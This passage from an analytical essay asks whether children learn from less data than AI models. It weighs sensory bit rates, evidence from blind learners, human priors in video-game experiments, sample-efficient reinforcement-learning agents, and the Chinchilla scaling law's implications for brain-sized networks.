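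*On the efficiency of human intelligence*, an earlier blog post about a 2023-era model called Llama 65B, estimates that a three-year-old would need to have taken in 474,000 bits a second to match the model's 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected rate for the eyes is about 25 times that. To match a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, the child would need about 13.5 million bits a second, slightly more than the eyes deliver. If bits are the right unit, a child has therefore taken in as much data as a current model by around three or four years of age.

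Patel counts in tokens and gets a very different answer. He estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood comes to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, current training sets are 150 to 400 times larger. According to the LessWrong post, a child's experience in tokens plausibly matches a frontier corpus, but matching one by age 12 would take 200,000 tokens for every waking second. Nobody knows how many tokens a second of sight is worth, because it depends on how much of the detail a learner can throw away. A child looking at the same bedroom wall for an hour receives about 43 billion bits and learns almost nothing from most of them.

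*On the efficiency of human intelligence* replies that the internet is repetitive too, and that repetition may help a learner find out what matters. Both points are reasonable, but the corrected estimate of 4 bits per token already allows for the predictability of English within a passage, while the estimate of bits from the retina doesn't allow for a view that barely changes from one minute to the next. The factor of 15 is therefore better read as an upper limit.

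### People who cannot see or hear

Byrnes points out in his comments on the LessWrong post that blind people do without visual data, however much of it sighted people take in. He believes, without having checked the figure, that more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, and more than 99.5 percent is visual or auditory. Yet he thinks people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need a missing sense. Patel argues the same, and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

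Neither of them cites a study, but their basic observation about blind people is hard to dispute, and it is strong evidence against the idea that children learn quickly because they see so much. If Byrnes's percentages are right, a blind 12-year-old has received at most about 24 trillion bits through the other senses, which is around a seventh of the information in a large training set rather than 15 times as much. For a deafblind child, it would be less than a tenth. If a hundredfold cut in data leaves general intelligence intact, most of that data contributed little to it.

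One reply is that the percentages may be badly off. According to a guess in the post, hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together double the visual total. In that case, a blind child would lose only half of the data and still have about 15 times as much as a large corpus contains. The two guesses about the other senses differ by a factor of about 100, and neither is based on a measurement.

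A better reply holds whatever the percentages are. Even on Byrnes's figures, a deafblind 12-year-old has received about 12 trillion bits through touch, movement and the remaining senses, more than 20,000 times the information in 100 million words. Such a child can still learn that a cup is solid and that it falls when let go, and can attach a word to it afterwards. A text-only model has to work all of this out from which words occur together. Blind and deafblind people show that nobody needs most of the visual stream, but their example leaves open whether a modest amount of direct experience of the world would greatly reduce the amount of text a language model needs.

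The children in these examples also choose much of their own data. A blind child can reach for an object again or ask what it is. Another commenter on the post pointed out that people can look for information they lack and get feedback on their mistakes, while pretraining uses text that other people wrote for other purposes. Patel also gives no count of signed words to support his point about deaf people, and a deaf child raised among fluent signers may take in as much language by eye as others do by ear.

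Byrnes also objected, reasonably, that if the comparison includes what sighted people see, it should include the images that developers train frontier models on. These would add a lot to the models' total. The factors of 57 and 15 both compare what a child sees with only the text a model learns from.

The BabyLM organisers have tried adding pictures at a small scale. Their track for images and text allows 100 million words, about half of them from captions, and 2.9 million images. At one image a second, a child would see that many in about two months of waking life. The better of the organisers' two systems averaged 55.8 on the language tasks, almost the same as the 55.4 for GPT-2 trained on text alone. No entrant beat the organisers' systems in 2024 or 2025. Charpentier and colleagues think the ready-made image representations they supplied may have held the models back. Still pictures with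 captions are also very different from what a child experiences, since a child can pick up an object and see what happens when it drops.

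## What evolution and earlier experience contribute

An adult playing an unfamiliar video game already knows about objects, gravity and keys, and a newborn arrives with a brain that evolution has shaped. This prior knowledge accounts for a good part of people's speed at new tasks. Researchers have estimated how much by hiding familiar cues from people, building human assumptions into a program, and giving people and neural networks the same few pictures to learn from.

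### How a prior saves data

Suppose a hidden rule sorts cards into two piles, "yes" and "no". A learner knows the rule is one of 1,000, all equally likely, and can ask about one card at a time. If it picks a card that half the rules would put in "yes" and half in "no", the answer eliminates 500 rules. Each further card chosen this way roughly halves the number left, so ten answers are enough to identify the rule. A learner who knows from experience that only four of the rules are ever used needs just two answers.

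Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, covers both cases:

P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule)

The last term is the prior, the probability the learner assigned to the rule before seeing any cards. If a rule predicted the wrong pile, its probability falls to zero, and the probabilities of the remaining rules rise so that they still total 1. With N equally likely rules, a learner needs about log₂ N yes-or-no answers to find the right one, if each answer eliminates half the remaining rules. That is just under 10 answers for 1,000 rules and 2 for four.

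Narrowing 1,000 rules to four therefore saves eight answers when every card is informative, and many more when most cards are useless. If the learner has to take cards as they come, and all the rules agree on 99 out of 100, finding the rule takes about 1,000 cards without the prior knowledge and about 200 with it.

A prior can also be wrong. If the true rule isn't among the four, a learner who considers only those four will never find it, because no answer can raise a probability of zero. A safer prior puts 99 percent of the probability on the four favourites and spreads the rest over the other 996 rules. After two well-chosen answers, a learner with this prior is 99 percent sure of the right rule if it is one of the favourites. If it isn't, ten answers are still enough to identify it.

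### Hiding familiar cues from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. They then changed how the game looked but kept its layout and rules. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

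| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
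| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Hiding which things were objects and making similar things look different had the largest individual effects. Knowing that keys open doors helped less. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time only to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire these ideas in roughly the order of their importance in the game. Babies have a notion of separate objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This match is suggestive, but it comes from a single game.

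Changing the pictures could have made the game harder for any learner, so the researchers also tested a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller version that it could handle. The program needed about 4 million actions with the original pictures, and hiding what objects were or which surfaces could be used made no significant difference. It needed nearly twice as many actions only when similar things looked different. Its network was convolutional, which means it applied the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so its design also included the assumption that things that look alike are alike.

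People finished a similar small game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. At that rate, the 20 minutes they took on the larger game with all the cues hidden would be about 60,000 actions. The 20-minute average may be too low, because many players gave up. Hiding the cues made people 11 times slower, but they still used less than a sixtieth of the actions that the program needed for an easier game. Some of the remaining advantage must also come from prior knowledge, since the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers also scrambled the controls and reversed gravity, they found the game extremely hard themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times, but they didn't measure how long other people would take.

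Prior knowledge hurt people in one small test. Thirty players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and walked straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building human assumptions into a program

If prior knowledge explains why people learn quickly, a program that starts with similar knowledge should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, EMPA, and compares it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. EMPA starts out assuming that a game consists of classes of objects, that objects affect one another only on contact, and that the player wins or loses when no objects of some class remain. It then uses Bayes'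 rule to work out the details of each game.

With only ten classes of object, more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games are possible. By the logarithm rule, about 125 perfectly chosen yes-or-no observations could identify any one of them. People and EMPA usually learned a game in a few hundred actions, so even an enormous set of possibilities needn't require much data if the learner can tell which observations would be informative. EMPA deliberately brings together objects that it has never seen touch. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this strategy with random exploration, EMPA failed at many games.

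They measured learning by multiplying the share of a game's levels a player completed by the number completed per action. EMPA came within a factor of ten of people, in either direction, on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning program that started from scratch, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People usually touched a deadly object only a few times, whereas Double DQN did so hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid it. Everyone played with plain coloured blocks, so people couldn't have relied on recognising keys or monsters. As in the platform game, their more general ideas about objects and causes were enough for fast learning.

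EMPA had considerable help, however. It received a list of the objects and their positions, while people had to look at the screen. The researchers also wrote the games in the same language that EMPA uses for its guesses, so the true rules were always among the possibilities it considered. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work if the games fit that language less closely. EMPA's success still shows that learning these games at human speed doesn't require an unusual learning rule, since ordinary Bayesian updating is fast enough when combined with good assumptions, exploration and planning. But EMPA isn't a neural network, so its success doesn't show that a network could learn the same assumptions from data.

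### Starting people and networks from a similar point

Neural networks can get their prior from earlier training. In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) compared adults with six networks already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection. Both had to sort computer-generated objects into three invented categories. They saw the same 36 labelled images six times, with a test on 51 new images after each round.

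People got 75 percent of the new images right in the last round. At their best, the three older networks averaged 75 percent and the three newer ones averaged 83 percent. Guessing would score 33 percent. The networks were about as data-efficient as people, measured by the gain in test accuracy per training image.

The networks did differ from people in how much better they performed on images they had studied than on new ones. The gap averaged 0.2 percentage points for people and ranged from about 5 to 26 points for the networks. Huber and colleagues conclude that networks first learn details of the training images and only later learn what carries over to other images. The gap may exaggerate this delay, because the networks were already clearly above chance on new images by the second round, as people were, and much of the gap came from how well the networks had memorised the old ones.

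This is good evidence that a pretrained network can learn a simple new distinction from a few dozen pictures, but weaker evidence that networks match people in general. Only 12 people took part, and the comparison uses the seven who started at chance and clearly improved. Excluding the four who showed no clear learning makes people look better, while using each network's best round makes the networks look better. People also saw each image for only 0.3 seconds. Earlier work that Huber and colleagues cite found people better than networks at learning new objects from one or a few examples.

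### Learning a game in two hours

Better algorithms can also reduce the data needed, even without prior knowledge. The Atari test with 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play per game, shows this well because the programs usually tested start each game with random weights. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns to predict the game and then plans with its predictions.

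One network turns the screen into a compact description. A second uses that description and a possible action to predict the next description and the points gained. A third picks out promising actions, and a fourth estimates how many points will follow. After each real step, training brings the predicted description closer to the one computed from the actual screen, so the program learns how the game works even while it scores nothing.

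To choose an action, the program tries several in its learned model, gives most of its remaining simulations to the promising ones, and takes the one with the highest estimated total. It then trains the network that suggests actions to prefer that choice. It also searches again from old experiences with its improved model, so it can learn something new from the same recorded moment several times.

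The benchmark scores each game as (program − random) / (human − random), so random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 over 26 games. Recomputing these from their list of scores gives about 2.68 and 1.23. The program beat the human score on 15 games, but a few very large wins raise the mean.

| Game | Random score | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score (random = 0, human = 1) |
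|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 | 0.19 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Its big wins are mostly in games that reward quick reactions and give points often. In Private Eye, points are rare and a player has to search widely to find them. In Freeway, a player scores only after crossing a busy road, which random moves rarely achieve. A person can guess from the picture that the chicken is supposed to get across. Still, several simpler programs that also started from nothing scored more than 20 in Freeway in the same comparison.

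In 2019, a program called SimPLe scored a mean of only 0.44 with the same two hours of play. The improvement to 2.43 came from better methods, because neither program had any information about the games beforehand. Planning with a learned model was only one way to improve the score. A program called BBF reached a mean of 2.25 without it, though its median was only 0.92.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

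In Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make tools and dig deep underground before finding a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, a program that trains on imagined play, and presents it as the first to find diamonds from scratch without human examples. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's 20 steps a second. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, not counting the time they spent learning the game.

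*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that found diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It first learned to predict video of human play, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. It was then trained by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, starting from moments in the recordings, while a penalty kept its behaviour close to what it had learned from people.

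The recordings came to about 2,500 hours, a hundredth of what an earlier program, VPT, had used with worse results. Only a small part of the video needed a record of the players' keystrokes and mouse movements, around 100 hours in one test. The result shows that Dreamer 4 can get a diamond, but not that it can do so reliably. Unlike the earlier Dreamer, it also had thousands of hours of human play to copy, so the amounts of data the two Dreamers used aren't directly comparable.

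### Whether imagined play is data

These programs look much less efficient if their imagined experience counts as data, as Byrnes thought it should in comparisons with people. The card example suggests a way to decide whether to count it. Working out what each of 1,000 possible rules implies about a card could take a learner 1,000 small calculations, but only the answer gives it new information about which rule is true.

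Imagined play works the same way. A model learned from 100,000 real steps can help the program use those steps more fully, but it can't supply facts about the game that were absent from both the steps and the program's prior. Wang and colleagues prove that errors in the learned model limit the accuracy of estimates from imagined play, so their program relies on real rewards early in training, when the model is still poor.

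The number of imagined steps is a poor measure of learning, as results on simulated robots show. For each decision, EfficientZero V2 imagined 32 states and a rival program, TD-MPC2, imagined 9,216. With the same amount of real experience, their average scores were 723 and 741. Counting imagined states as data would make TD-MPC2 look nearly 300 times less data-efficient, even though the two programs learned about equally well. It makes more sense to treat imagined play as computation.

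People seem to do something similar. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggests that planning with a mental model is essential to human intelligence, and that some of this learning may happen during dreams or quiet wakefulness. Any comparison should therefore count imagined experience for both people and programs, or leave it out for both. Byrnes is still right that a program which needs millions of imagined games may work very differently from a person. The difference would be in how they use their data, and it would matter a great deal to anyone predicting how much computing power a humanlike learner needs.

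### What the genome can carry

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a version of his essay, that the genome is too small for evolution to have done our pretraining, which is a common defense of machines in lifetime comparisons. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, with only 1 to 2 percent coding for proteins, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller than he says, at about 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record. With Patel's figure of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, there is one bit of genome for every 17,000 synapses, so a child can't have inherited a setting for each one.

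The genome is too small to hold weights on the scale of a frontier model, but it leaves room for a very large saving of data. If it had nothing else to specify, its 750 megabytes could hold 1.5 billion weights at 4 bits each, enough for a small language model. More importantly, a prior can save far more data than it takes to write down. Telling the card player which four rules to consider takes at most 40 bits (ten for each rule), yet it saves about 800 cards when most cards are useless.

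Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, while the equivalent of training the weights still happens within a lifetime. He credits Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, with arguing that the loss functions mattered more than the settings. In animals, these loss functions would include inborn rewards for relieving hunger, avoiding pain, gaining social approval and satisfying curiosity.

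Some experimental evidence supports the case for curiosity. In the small platform game, a standard reinforcement-learning program didn't come close to finishing after 10 million steps, because its only reward was for reaching the end. The program that succeeded in about 4 million actions had an extra reward for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. A reward like this takes little space to describe, so a genome could plausibly carry it. How much of people's advantage comes from such rewards is unknown.

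Some animals seem to inherit more than rewards and settings. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* argues that evolution has to pass its solutions through a "genomic bottleneck", a compact set of instructions for growing circuits that can perform complex tasks with little experience. Spiders spin webs and squirrels find their way through trees on far less data than any comparable machine would need. The essay suggests that a similar compression step might help artificial networks learn from less data, but it reports no experiment that shows this.

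It is harder to say what people inherit. A two-month-old's notion of an object could be inborn or learned from two months of looking, and Tsividis and colleagues treat the source of such knowledge as an open question. Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why pretrained models still need so much data for each new skill. The image experiment is a partial answer, because its pretrained networks learned three new categories from 36 pictures, but a professional skill is a much harder test.

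### Learning to drive

Driving depends heavily on prior experience. Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn, and he accepts that the 16 years before it should also count as data. Even counting those years, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

Someone who is awake for 15 hours a day has had about 88,000 waking hours by age 16. Waymo's cars have driven roughly 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver. At 30 miles an hour, that is nearly 7 million hours, or about 75 times the teenager's waking life. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, or about 3,800 times the teenager's waking life at the same speed. Tesla's total fits Patel's range, but Waymo's road miles fall well below it. Neither total shows how much data the systems needed, since the companies may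 not have trained on every mile and most miles are uneventful. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, so a lack of imagined practice can't explain the gap.

Teenagers and driverless cars also have to meet different standards. Newly licensed teenagers crash much more often than experienced drivers, while a company that wants to run cars without anyone at the wheel has to make serious accidents very rare. A person would need far more than 20 hours to learn to drive that safely, and many people never do.

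The programs described here don't meet Byrnes's challenge, which was to learn to drive from 30 hours of practice after a machine's equivalent of a childhood. EfficientZero V2 starts learning each game from scratch, and EMPA's designers wrote its assumptions. Dreamer 4 comes closest because, like a child in the back seat of a car, it learned mostly by watching. It needed a record of the controls for only a small part of the video. But the video showed Minecraft, the same game it was learning to play. Hafner and colleagues hope later versions will learn about the world in general from web videos. A version that did so and then learned to drive from 30 hours of practice would prove Byrnes wrong.

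## How much data larger models save

Larger language models reach a given loss on fewer tokens than smaller ones. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using networks that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and were trained on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The larger networks also needed fewer steps of gradient descent to reach the same loss. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites those experiments as evidence that larger models need less data.

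The human brain has many more connections than any known language model has parameters. Its size could explain why people learn from so little data, if larger models need much less data than smaller ones. According to formulas fitted to hundreds of training runs, even unlimited parameters would reduce the data a compute-optimal model needs to reach the same performance by a factor of only about 7 or 8.

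### The Chinchilla law

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much computation to make their models 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

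To test whether a smaller model trained on more text would do better, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same computation as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

Part of the disagreement came from how the two groups ran their experiments. Developers normally shrink the steps of gradient descent towards the end of training, and a run does best when this schedule matches its length. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and measured losses partway through, when the steps were still large. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made shorter training look worse than it is and contributed to the advice to favour larger models. Many of Kaplan's models were also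 very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that researchers now call the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β control how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, doubling the parameters reduces the parameter term by about a fifth.

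The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the training results from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed. Rounding in the published constants had made the errors worse.

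| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply that a compute-optimal model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. That contradicted the 20 used to train Chinchilla and the results of the other two methods in the same paper. The corrected constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant as models grow because the two exponents are nearly equal.

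### What unlimited parameters would save

Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. With that product fixed, the loss is lowest when a 1 percent increase in parameters would help exactly as much as a 1 percent increase in data. If one of them helped more, the developer could do better by shifting computation towards it. A 1 percent increase in N shrinks the parameter term by about α percent, and a 1 percent increase in D shrinks the data term by about β percent, so at the compute-optimal point

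α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

With unlimited parameters, the parameter term would vanish. The developer could then cut the data from D to some smaller amount D′, until the data term alone had grown to equal the old total:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Rearranging gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

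This comes to 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. In the corrected fit, the two terms are almost equal at the compute-optimal point, so if one is removed, the other can roughly double without changing their sum. The data term doubles when the data falls by a factor of about 7.

The result depends only on the exponents, so large uncertainty about A and B doesn't affect it directly. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.02 for each exponent. Shifting each exponent up or down by that much keeps the saving between 6.4 and 8.0. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to a different collection of web text, assuming that the two exponents were equal, and got 0.3527 for both, which also gives a saving of 7.1.

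### Why the starting point matters

Many models are far from compute-optimal, and for them the saving can be much smaller or much larger. For example, a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens has a parameter term of 0.0443 and a data term of 0.0311 in the corrected fit, for a total of 0.0754. Without the parameter term, the data term could grow to 2.42 times its size without raising the total, so about 11 times less data would be enough (2.42^(1/0.3658)).

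The same calculation for four models gives:

| Model | Training tokens | Saving, original fit | Saving, corrected fit | Tokens an unlimited model would still need, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters | 300 billion | 2.1 | 2.4 | 124 billion |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 5.2 | 7.4 | 188 billion |
| 405 billion parameters | 15.6 trillion | 5.9 | 11 | 1.4 trillion |
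| 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 78 | 166 | 90 billion |

Gopher had many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, so adding more would have saved little data. The 8-billion-parameter model is at the other extreme, with almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Its parameter term is more than five times its data term, and most of its training data produced only small improvements, which a larger model could have made with much less text.

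Reaching the small model's loss doesn't take an enormous network. The corrected fit gives these requirements for a loss of 2.02:

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Saving compared with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1 |
| 70 billion | 362 billion | 41 |
| 405 billion | 176 billion | 85 |
| 5 trillion | 117 billion | 128 |
| 100 trillion | 99 billion | 152 |
| Unlimited | 90 billion | 166 |

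The first ninefold increase in model size cuts the data needed by a factor of 41, but going from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion saves only another 16 percent of the data.

A 70-billion-parameter model would also need only about a fifth of the training computation, but it would cost nearly nine times as much to run. Developers who expect heavy use therefore have good reason to train a small model for a very long time. The factor of 166 mostly measures how much data they are willing to use to make the model cheap to run.

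Some of the billions of miles of data used to train self-driving cars may also be making up for small networks, which have to fit on a computer in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The constants for text can't be used to estimate how many of the miles are making up for network size, because driving data would have its own exponents.

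### The brain-size argument

The human brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 150 trillion synapses. Developers rarely publish the size of their largest models, but outside estimates put them at around 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times larger than a frontier model. On this view, people learn from less data because they have bigger networks, and models might need as little data once they are as large. Evolution would plausibly favour a large network, because nobody lives long enough to hear a trillion words.

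Patel rejects this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He points out that the parameter and data terms in the Chinchilla law are separate, so adding parameters can't remove the loss that comes from having too little data. Even infinitely many parameters would cut the data a compute-optimal model needs by a factor of only about 10, while people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

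Patel's factor of 10 is slightly too high, and a brain-sized model would save less data than one of unlimited size. Suppose a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters and trains on 100 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range. In the corrected fit, a brain-sized model, with 100 trillion to 150 trillion parameters, would reach the same loss with about a fifth of the data. It would still need around 20 trillion tokens, or 100,000 times Patel's figure of 200 million words for a person.

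The overtrained model with 8 billion parameters is the most favorable case for scale, but even there, a larger model would not close the gap with people. A model of unlimited size would need 90 billion tokens to match it, which is still 450 times the figure for a person.

What would an unlimited model learn from a child's share of language? With 100 million tokens, the corrected fit gives

1.8172 + 2,085.43/(100,000,000)^0.3658 ≈ 4.29

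A loss of 4.29 corresponds to an even choice among about 73 tokens. The 405-billion-parameter model has a predicted loss of 1.89, equivalent to a choice among fewer than 7. According to the same formula, a compute-optimal model with 26 million parameters and about 710 million training tokens would predict text as well as the unlimited network. The original constants give the unlimited network a loss of 3.85, or a choice among 47 tokens. With either set of constants, it would be a very poor language model after one pass over that much text.

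### Does the reply hold up?

The least certain number in the brain-size argument is how many parameters a synapse is worth. It could be several, because a synapse changes over time in complicated ways, or less than one, because much of that activity has no use in learning. Model size is also harder to state because most frontier models use only some of their parameters for each token. But neither uncertainty helps the brain-size argument against Patel, because his calculation already lets the model have any number of parameters.

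The problem with Patel's reply is that the Chinchilla law compares how much text two models need to reach the same loss, while the gap of thousands to millions is between the amounts of text that people and models receive. People predict the next token much less accurately than a frontier model does, yet they can hold a conversation and learn a trade. A brain-sized network might therefore acquire a person's skills at a much higher loss, with much less data than it would need to match the frontier model's loss. The law can't be used to estimate how much less, because it has no term for skills.

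The law might also have the wrong form. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested Patel's starting assumption, that parameters and data reduce the loss independently, on two large sets of training runs. They found that increasing both together helps more than the separate terms allow. The Chinchilla law was accurate for balanced models but wrong by several percent when a model had far too many parameters for its data, or far too few. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

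L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, the new formula is the same as the Chinchilla law. On the paper's two main sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula reduced the average percentage error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On the original Chinchilla results, k was much closer to 1, and the new formula did about as well as the Chinchilla law.

This correction strengthens Patel's conclusion, because unlimited parameters save even less data once the formula accounts for the interaction between model size and data. The power k applies both before and after the parameter term disappears, so it cancels, and the saving at the compute-optimal point is still (1 + β/α)^(1/β), but with different fitted exponents. On one full set of runs, the saving falls from a factor of 14 with the Chinchilla formula to 7.7 with the new one, and on the other it falls from 8.1 to 2.7.

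Extrapolating either formula is risky, however. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla law describes its own data well when fitted to all of it, but predicts larger runs less accurately the further they are from the runs used for fitting. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data, and found other constants that match the results at least as well as those from the standard fitting method. Estimates from these fits differed by factors of between 14 and 146 for the computation needed to reach a given loss far beyond the tested range.

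An infinitely large network is further outside that range than any real one, so the exact figure of 7.1 is unreliable. But size could close the gap only if the exponents were very wrong. If α and β were equal, both would have to be about 0.1 for unlimited parameters to cut the data a compute-optimal model needs by a factor of 1,000, and about 0.06 for a factor of 100,000. None of the fits of the Chinchilla formula described here has an exponent below 0.24.

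### Very large networks and very little data

No experiment has come close to the brain's combination of many connections and little data. An adult who has 100 trillion synapses and has heard 200 million words has heard one word for every 500,000 synapses. In the Chinchilla experiments, the largest network had about 16 billion parameters, and the smallest training set had 5 billion tokens, 50 times a 13-year-old's 100 million words.

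The formulas appear to become less accurate when models have very little training text for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter from their main fit. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models trained with similar computation. Kaplan and colleagues used a different formula, which fitted well except when they reduced the training set to about 20 million tokens. One pass through that text took only 40 steps of gradient descent, and the networks soon began to memorise it instead of learning patterns that apply to new text.

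These failures don't show that large networks must use small datasets poorly. The Chinchilla law describes training in which a model sees nearly all of its text once. A very large network that makes a single pass over 100 million tokens takes few steps, so it can benefit little from its size. Mandal and colleagues' group of networks made hundreds of passes over 100 million tokens and reached a loss of 2.987, far below the 4.29 that the law gives for a model of unlimited size.

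Their text and tokens differed from Hoffmann's, so the two losses aren't strictly comparable, but the scales seem similar. Mandal's baseline reached a loss of 3.00 with 1.2 billion tokens, and the corrected Chinchilla fit predicts 2.81 for a model of unlimited size trained on that amount. Most of the gap between 2.987 and 4.29 therefore probably comes from the training method. Kim and colleagues also found a steeper parameter exponent with strong regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its data.

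Patel is right that making current models larger won't produce human sample efficiency if they are trained in the current way. His stronger conclusion, that people must be on a different scaling curve, is also reasonable, but the difference could lie in how a large network uses its data. A brain may need both its size and a method that makes the size useful. The Chinchilla law can't rule this out because it was fitted to models that were all trained in much the same way.

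### Examples of a new task

The savings described so far are reductions in a model's total training data, so they belong to the lifetime comparison. Larger models probably also need fewer examples to learn a new task, but the evidence is weaker and doesn't provide a reliable estimate.

The best reason to expect it comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training data. As the models grew, their loss on this text fell in parallel with their loss on text like the training data. A larger model therefore starts a new subject with a lower loss, before it has seen any examples. Like the head start in the made-up learners, this would matter most for easy targets.

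Size doesn't help much if a model has had too little training. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

A model trained on too little data may be unable to learn a new task from a prompt. The 2025 BabyLM models, trained on 100 million words, couldn't do so reliably, and nobody has tested whether a network near the size of a brain would do better with the same data.

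Claude Opus 5's large lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on the invented games of *DiG-bench* doesn't show whether larger models need less data either. The models come from different companies, neither of which has published its model's size, and they also differ in training data and methods. To find out how much of the lead comes from size, researchers would have to give the same examples to models that differ only in number of parameters, which is easier to do in finetuning experiments.

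## Using more computation on the same data

Until recently, developers could get more text than they had the computation to train on, so they had little reason to use it sparingly. Computation is now growing much faster than the supply of text.

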